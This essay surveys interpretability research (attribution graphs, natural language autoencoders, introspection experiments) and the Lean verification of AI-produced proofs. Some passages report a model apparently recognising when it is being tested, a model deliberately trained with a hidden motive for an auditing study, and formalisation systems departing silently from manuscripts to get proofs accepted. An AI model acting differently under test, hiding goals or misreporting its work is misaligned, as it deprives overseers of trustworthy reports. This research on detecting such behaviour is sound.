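The graphs also do not explain the model's attention, which moves information between words. When the model correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marked B as correct, but not to whatever had identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

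These problems affect the Dallas result less because Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented Haiku's method, the swap would probably have failed. The result still depends on how the substitute defines a "Texas" feature, and the swap can't show that the graph found every other route to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

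### Turning an activation into English

Trained researchers need considerable time to interpret each graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to do the interpreting instead in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation and the code is ordinary English.

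Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system built from three copies of the same model, which works in four steps:

1. The first copy, which stays unchanged, reads a text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
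4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match.

Step 4 doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points to two choices that keep the descriptions in fluent English. Before the main training, both copies learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style of those summaries.

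The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. If $h$ is an original activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average of all the activations in the test, then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the test. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always guesses the average. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and doing no better than the average scores 0.

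Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 3) and (5, 7), so the average is (3, 5). Each activation is at a squared distance of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ from the average. If the reconstructions are (2, 4) and (4, 6), each has a squared error of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and the score is

$$1 - \frac{2}{8} = 0.75.$$

The systems for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, so converting to English and back lost about 20% to 40% of the variation. Each system read a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The formula only compares lists of numbers, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

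### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, the first part of a description describes a state as responding to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the second part interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

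In the Dallas example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first gives any idea of how the model arrived at Texas. If the reconstructor recovered only "Texas", both descriptions would score the same. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, by contrast, tests what the representation does.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports the objection. Šekrst and Geld report that the team deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims that were related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. A false claim can therefore still help the reconstruction somewhat if it is close to the truth. The trends were noisy,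 and invented details did not become rarer during training. The experiment also did not cover claims about the model's thinking, which readers most want to check.

The reconstruction score is still some evidence of what the activation contains. If a description mentions a rabbit and that helps rebuild the activation, the activation probably carries information related to rabbits. But the score can't establish that the model is planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit".

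The method's developers answer the objection by confirming its findings in other ways. In the rabbit example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, a model ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that the model had stored this answer, and attribution graphs supported that explanation. When descriptions suggested that a model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, the researchers found training data in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not.

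Anthropic likewise advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes rather than single claims, and looking for independent confirmation before fully trusting them. One description falsely claimed that a text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to detect.

Šekrst and Geld reply that independent confirmation is least available where people most want to use the method. For example, Anthropic found descriptions suggesting that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the measure rose and fell as expected when they made test prompts more realistic or altered the relevant activations. These results are good evidence that some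 state in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't show that the model believed it was being tested, because a state that registered artificial wording would produce the same results.

The method seems useful for finding leads. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to discover it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the motive. An auditor of an ordinary model would have no known answer to check against, and would have to separate the occasional good lead from many bad ones.

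Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part about what the state does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. The rabbit experiment suggests an easy way to test it, which starts with editing the claim and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported the claim. If it does, the researcher can use the change to alter the model and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

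### Training a model to explain itself

A model might learn to report its own internal steps accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them.

They used existing interpretability methods to produce the right answers to three kinds of question, and trained models on tens of thousands of examples:

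- **What does this feature represent?** If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **What would happen if part of the activation changed?** The model predicts how its answer to "Paris is the capital of" would change if the researchers inserted an activation from a prompt about Rome.
- **Which part of the prompt mattered?** The model predicts whether its answer would change without the words "Hint: B".

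In the main experiment, different models learned to describe features of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows two scores out of 100. The first is another model's rating of how closely descriptions of unfamiliar features matched the reference labels. The second measures how well a description of a whole activation predicted where in a text that activation pattern would be strong.

| Model giving the explanation | New features | Whole activations |
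|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, explaining itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an untrained converter | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explaining model: copy the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained its own activations much better than Qwen or the far larger Llama explained them. It also matched the copying method with only 0.8% of the training data. But the earlier version of Llama did just as well, which suggests that the advantage comes from similarity to the target model rather than from being the same model. Activations also need converting before a model of a different size can use them. Training the converter in advance sharply raised the larger Llama's scores, so some of the original gap came from the conversion.

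The training teaches a model to reproduce the output of other interpretability methods, including their mistakes. Li and colleagues also kept the target model fixed while they trained a copy to explain it. Strictly speaking, the copy is therefore explaining an earlier version of itself, and further training could make its explanations out of date.

### Does a model look inward or guess?

A report about an internal state can be correct without being based on that state. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about people. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies it to experiments that seem to show language models observing their own activations.

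Under one strong definition, introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access: the model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the prompt alone. The second is that the model must represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than just use them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed some limit could be very accurate without meeting the second condition.

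In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences describing ethical or unethical actions into two groups according to a model's activations. They then showed the model examples from each group and asked it to sort new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier, given only the representation of the words before the model's first layer, could do as well as the model. When they based the groups on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to ethics, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group. The model could therefore have succeeded in the earlier experiment by reading the sentences, without any special access to its activations.

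In another experiment, Lindsey added an activation pattern for a concept to Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected "thought". The models sometimes did, and they rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. This result is harder to dismiss because the words of the prompt could not have revealed the injection. But the models might have detected only that something was unusual.

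To separate the two possibilities, Singh and colleagues added prompts that told a model it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced the original result, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. Given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers could not test the original Claude model, which is not available outside Anthropic. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but do not rule it out.

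The second condition is probably too strict for someone who wants an explanation of a conclusion. A report that reliably depended on the state that produced the answer would be useful even if the model had no concept of its own states.

### Correct reports with the wrong cause

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this dependence directly. A causal bypass occurs when a model reports a state correctly but bases the report on something else that usually accompanies that state. Similarly, a person who guesses a room's temperature from the time of day may be right on most days, but will be wrong if someone turns on the heating at midnight.

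Tang and colleagues trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active one neuron was at a given word. They first tested each model with the neuron behaving naturally. They then set the neuron's activity to a different value and checked whether the report changed to match.

After ordinary training on correct answers, the models did well on the first test and often badly on the second. Their reports of altered values were no better than chance for signals in late layers, away from the end of the text. So the models had learned to use other clues to estimate what the neuron would normally do.

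The researchers largely fixed this by altering the neuron during training too. Their training objective is

$$L = w L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w) L_{\text{altered}} + \beta L_{\text{drift}}.$$

The first two terms penalise wrong reports of natural and altered values, and the third penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. With this training, reports followed the altered values much more closely. The advantage on natural values was largest for unfamiliar kinds of text, where the usual clues were less reliable.

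The improvement carried over to other positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of training. A model that correctly reports one internal quantity may therefore be unreliable on another. This problem probably affects Li and colleagues' third kind of question most, because the explaining model then receives only the prompt, not the relevant activation.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

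Another problem is that training a model on a fixed set of explanations may change the behaviour they describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's explanations can still track such changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. They took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training, and used a penalty to discourage that behaviour from changing.

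Some of the model's behaviour still changed during training. Suppose the model originally answered A with a hint and B without it, but after training answers B both times. The training examples would lead it to say that removing the hint changes its answer, even though removing it no longer makes a difference.

In new cases where the old and current behaviour required different explanations, the models mostly described their current behaviour, a pattern Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. They did so 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral verdicts that might depend on whether a story was in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the models described their old behaviour better than their current behaviour.

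They also copied activations between pairs of prompts, one layer and word position at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the penalty. The same parts of the computation thus seem to influence both the answer and the explanation.

This is better evidence than a correct explanation alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses a record of how it reached its answer. Each question about the answer contained the original prompt, so the model may have processed the prompt again and predicted its own response. Guo and colleagues do not claim that it has metacognitive awareness or access to all its internal computations. A reliable prediction is enough to find out whether a hint changed the answer. Whether the model is using a record or making a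 prediction matters when the question is which argument changed its answer, because several processes could have produced the same change.

### From single steps to a long argument

A medical example is the closest of these demonstrations to scientific reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and other symptoms, and asked Haiku which further symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fitted a different diagnosis. The model had evidently used an unstated hypothesis, and a doctor could compare that hypothesis with the model's written rationale.

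In another case, Haiku suggested asking a patient about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. Features for both conditions were active, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each. This difficulty is more common with philosophical arguments. If researchers found features for "consent" and "harm", they still couldn't tell whether the model had treated consent as outweighing harm or had only mentioned both.

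Long texts are also difficult to analyse with these methods. An attribution graph explains one token and treats everything the model has already written as part of the input. To explain the conclusion of a ten-page proof, researchers would have to trace it to earlier lines, then trace those lines in turn. Even after researchers remove minor connections, a graph for one token often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Natural language autoencoders need less human labour, but they write hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing a single layer at every position in a 10,000-token argument would produce three million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts.

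*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models grow. Nobody can yet give a complete internal account of how a model reached the thesis of an essay or the main idea of a long proof. A developer who claims that internal evidence supports such an account should be able to name the steps researchers tested and the interventions they used.

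A more realistic use is to test one suspicious step. Suppose the estimate in a model's research report matches the figure the user hoped for. Researchers with access to the model could resample the reasoning to find where the estimate became likely, trace that step, and suppress the features for the user's figure. If the estimate changed, as the 0.8 did in the cosine example, they would have good evidence that the model had worked backwards from that figure. If it stayed the same, they could not rule this out, because the figure might have influenced the estimate through a path missing from the graph.

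## Checking an AI-written mathematical proof

When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he also published a four-page note on how he and the company's model Claude had arrived at it. The theorem would stand even if the note were entirely wrong, because several programs have checked the proof, provided that what they checked is in fact a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

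### How Lean checks a proof

The programs check proofs written in the language Lean. Mathematicians call the translation of a statement or proof into such a language formalisation. A one-line example is the sum behind the triangle problem:

```
theorem third_side : 5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2 := by norm_num
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement. The part after `:=` tells Lean how to build a proof, and here an arithmetic routine called `norm_num` builds the whole proof. Such routines can be complicated and may contain bugs, but Lean does not rely on them being right, because a small program called the kernel checks the detailed proof they produce against a fixed set of logical rules.

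The kernel treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list of words" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so the kernel assigns type Q to the result of applying it to a proof of P. The kernel works out the type of each piece in this way and rejects the proof if the final type differs from the stated theorem. A long proof may need millions of these steps, but each one is simple.

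### What a person still has to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Lecture notes from a course at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Vietnam, illustrate this with the claim that every prime number above 2 is odd. A faulty formalisation can replace the condition "p is greater than 2" with "p equals 4". Since 4 is not prime, the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean therefore accepts the theorem under the name `primes_are_odd`, although it applies to no number.

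Mistakes in a formal statement can be hard to spot. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) describes an inequality that AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, quickly proved for a project on prime numbers. The formal statement contained the term $n^{3/2}$, but it used whole-number division, which rounds 3/2 down to 1, so the term meant $n^1$. For $n = 100$, this gave 100 instead of the intended 1,000. The proof was valid, but it proved the wrong inequality. Tao, a Fields medallist, thought this probably happened because he had not reviewed an AI-written formalisation carefully enough.

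*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) evaluates AI translations of 400 graduate-level statements and treats Lean's acceptance as only the first check. A statement that Lean accepts may still omit an assumption, apply to the wrong kind of object or be empty, like the one about 4. The definitions also need checking, because a theorem about prime numbers is no use if the file defines "prime" incorrectly. Checking them is much easier when a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that many people have read and used.

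The next risk is that the proof has a gap. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof and then use the statement as though it were proved, though it gives a warning. Users can also declare an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and also reveals any use of `sorry`. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. Roughly, these let people treat statements that imply each other as equal, treat equivalent objects as one object, and pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Anything else on the list needs an explanation.

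The kernel may have a bug too. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version.

These checks are possible only if the author releases the files. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not check it during that time.

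### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take

$$\frac{17{,}000{,}000 \times 10}{3{,}600} \approx 47{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

which is more than five years without sleep, or almost 24 years of 2,000 working hours each. Ten seconds is also optimistic for a line that depends on definitions in other files.

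Nobody has to read it all to know that the theorem is true. The part that a person must read is Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which in ordinary notation is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In words, every zero of the zeta function lies on one vertical line in the complex plane, except those at the negative even numbers. The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one.

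The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and there is good evidence that the definition is correct. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed this part of the library in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They included the statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have tailored it to Claude's proof. They also proved a classic theorem about primes in the same project, which would have been difficult with faulty definitions.

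The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their announcement. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes further checks that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published. Together, the certification and Sutherland's checks covered each of the risks above.

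| Possible fault | How the checkers tested for it |
|---|---|
| The theorem is not really the Riemann hypothesis | They compared it with Mathlib's statement, and Sutherland also tested whether it could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent |
| A step is missing | They compiled all 175,187 files without errors |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | They listed its axioms and found only the three standard ones |
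| A checker has a bug | They ran several checkers by different programmers |
| The files contain code that could interfere with a checker | They ran the checkers on an inert export, which contains the proof but no code to run |

The machine checking was fast. One independent checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third checker at first rejected five files because they exceeded its limit on computation steps, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

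Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs have to assume that some system of logic is consistent, as does everything else in mathematics.

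### When the code and the prose differ

Lean proofs often come with a written version for people to read. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented both a written proof and a Lean version. The theorem is that solutions to the equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point at which they break down, in a finite time. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the formalisation took another 17.

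Some people disputed whether this was the right theorem. A copy of OpenAI's notes at CodeKK identifies the results as alternatives C and D in the official description of the problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger result, with no outside force. So even when a formal statement matches the official wording exactly, people can disagree about whether it captures the question they cared about.

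The Lean files confirm the theorem but not the 166-page manuscript. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this by distinguishing two tasks, both called automatic formalisation. The first is to prove a given formal statement, with a written argument as a guide, and it succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof. The second is to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and proof keeps its meaning.

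Their simplest example is the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who thought the successful check confirmed the written proof would have accepted a faulty argument, even though the claim is true.

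In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, one mismatch concerns an estimate for a function $F$. Let $N$ be the operation of taking a derivative in a certain direction, let $N^{-1}$ be the operation that undoes it, and let $\lVert F \rVert_m$ measure how large $F$ and its derivatives up to order $m$ can get. Then the two versions are

$$\lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_m \leq C_m \lVert F \rVert_{m+4} \;\text{(manuscript)}, \qquad \lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_m \leq K_m \lVert F \rVert_{m+5} \;\text{(Lean)},$$

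where $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of $F$.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both break $F$ into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers $k$, and add up bounds on their sizes. In the manuscript, the four extra derivatives make the bounds shrink like $|k|^{-4}$, but undoing $N$ can cost one power, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The number of waves with $|k|$ close to $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, so the total behaves like

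$$\sum_r r \cdot r^{-3} = \sum_r \frac{1}{r^2},$$

which is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with the power −4 instead and pays for it with a fifth derivative. The manuscript's estimate therefore looks right, but the Lean estimates that Bastounis and colleagues examined do not establish it.

A second, larger mismatch occurs in a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The manuscript relies on a standard result about an operation on functions. The Lean proof uses an easier version of that result and a different chain of inequalities, and its final bound depends on an extra quantity. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

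Neither mismatch threatens the theorem, because the Lean proof is complete and uses its own estimates rather than the manuscript's. The risk is that someone will use an intermediate result from the manuscript elsewhere, mistakenly believing that Lean has checked it.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. They write that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written proof is correct, which slightly overstates the case. If a Lean file proves the same lemmas in the same order as a paper, that is good evidence for those lemmas. But someone has to check that the two match, which is slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

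OpenAI replied, according to the Hindustan Times report on the company, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, also thinks that the Lean code solves the problem. If OpenAI and Hansen are right, the Lean proof is certified but hard to read, and the written proof still needs a referee. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

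Some tools make the comparison easier. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint", a map of every formalised statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. A referee could use it to compare each lemma in the paper with its formal counterpart, which would have exposed the missing derivative. Even if every statement matched, though, the formal proof could still use a different argument to get from one to the next.

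Leaving the comparison to AI has worked badly in at least one large project. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues examined the book and could not find a single one without a fatal error. Another user found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

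Departing from the text can also be useful. Scientific American describes a system from the company Math, Inc. that turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The company's systems can find and correct minor errors in papers as they translate. This helps the author if the system reports the corrections, but if it doesn't, the errors stay in the paper and the successful check makes the paper seem more reliable than it is.

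### What the hardness theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation, which concerns authors who define a number that may not exist. They summarise it informally as faithful formalisation being "harder than any computational problem".

Suppose that a program lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with whole-number coefficients. For a chosen $e$, a textbook defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which

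$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$. The identity is true of every number, but if $n_e$ does not exist, there is no number $r_e$ for it to be true of. On the definition that Bastounis and colleagues use, a faithful translator must translate the remark if $n_e$ exists and refuse if it doesn't.

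The polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$ has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets $n_e$ to 0 and $r_e$ to 1, and Lean confirms that $2^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$.

The theorem states that when $k$ is at least 9, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every $e$, whether $n_e$ exists. Even an algorithm that could look up answers to the halting problem would fail. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition produces harder and harder versions without limit, which is what the phrase about "any computational problem" refers to.

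This limit applies to a translator that must always answer and never be wrong, over an infinite family of definitions. It does not establish how often translators fail on the texts people actually write. The case of $x_1 + x_2 - n$ took one line to settle. Mathematicians also have no general method for deciding whether $n_e$ exists, yet they formalise a great deal.

Besides translating or refusing, a translator can output "I don't know", which Bastounis and colleagues themselves say a trustworthy system will often have to do. It can also write "suppose that $n_e$ exists" into the formal statement and leave the author to prove that it does. A good referee would ask for the same proof, because authors are supposed to show that an object exists before they use it.

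Bastounis and colleagues give a more ordinary reason for the Navier–Stokes mismatches, one that doesn't depend on the theorem. In the usual procedure, an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts some proof of the manuscript's theorem. The procedure doesn't reward staying close to the manuscript, and if the manuscript contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Developers could add a test for closeness, although the Meta project suggests that a good one is hard to build.

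### What people learned from the proofs

The Navier–Stokes manuscript is short enough to read, but mathematicians say they have learned little from it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not indicate which parts are important, which are routine or how one idea leads to another. He still thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

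The Riemann proof began without such a paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof's arguments and that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying".

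The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies answers for three of the choices and is met if at least one of them matches. The hypothesis was that any method for deciding whether all the conditions can be met at once needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm and a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

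In the same month, OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ operations for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, and the new one takes about $n^{2.25}$. For $n = 10{,}000$, that reduces the count from a trillion operations to a billion, ignoring constant factors, which may be large. Outside researchers have since independently proved that the method works, according to Andreas Maier in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In November, OpenAI published a proof that no method has a lower exponent.

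All four theorems are proved, but people can do more with some of the proofs than with others. One likely reason is that an algorithm is self-contained, so once researchers understand what it does, they can look for their own argument that it works and ignore the AI's. They can't do this with a proof whose main idea is spread over hundreds of estimates. The new proofs also provide evidence that Lean can't, because someone who finds a simpler proof of a result has evidently understood at least one reason why it is true.

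### Is a certified answer enough?

Philosophers argued about proofs that nobody could read long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof needed a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. He argued that accepting the four-colour theorem therefore meant changing the concept of proof and letting mathematics rest partly on an experiment, the computer run.

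Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because their colleague Simon is so brilliant. He argued that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to be able to survey a proof to recognize it as one, but that this is not part of what makes it a proof.

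Formalisation has weakened the comparison with Simon. Georges Gonthier formalised the four-colour theorem in 2005 in Coq, a system similar to Lean, so nobody now has to trust Appel and Haken's original programs. Anyone can also inspect any line of the Riemann proof, and anyone who doubts the checkers can write another. Tymoczko is still right that confidence in such a proof rests partly on evidence about machines. But most mathematicians who use a theorem with a long proof have never checked the proof themselves, and rely on evidence about their colleagues.

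The current dispute is more about what else a proof should provide than about whether to believe the theorems. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which can be checked mechanically without anyone understanding it, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, pass on and use. A logical proof used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without understanding some of its main ideas. AI systems can now produce one without the other. De Toffoli and Duede accept that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof makes the result certain, but they call it an answer and reserve "solution" for a proof that is both logical and intelligible.

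Mathematicians want proofs they can check as well as understand. William Thurston's work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces was full of insight, but Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that incomplete proofs had made one of his great theorems an obstacle for others. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was intelligible but very hard to check. That was partly why he started Flyspeck, a project to formalise it.

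Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Maynard, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). As quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, the medalists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. This prediction concerns a profession and its incentives, and it could come true even if every verdict were correct.

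A certified answer is arguably enough for many purposes. One well-known test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by trying every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$, or about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. Mathematicians could previously guarantee the result only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof covers that form too, so the guarantee now holds without the assumption. A programmer who relies on it gains nothing more from understanding the proof. The same is true of many other results that depended on the hypothesis.

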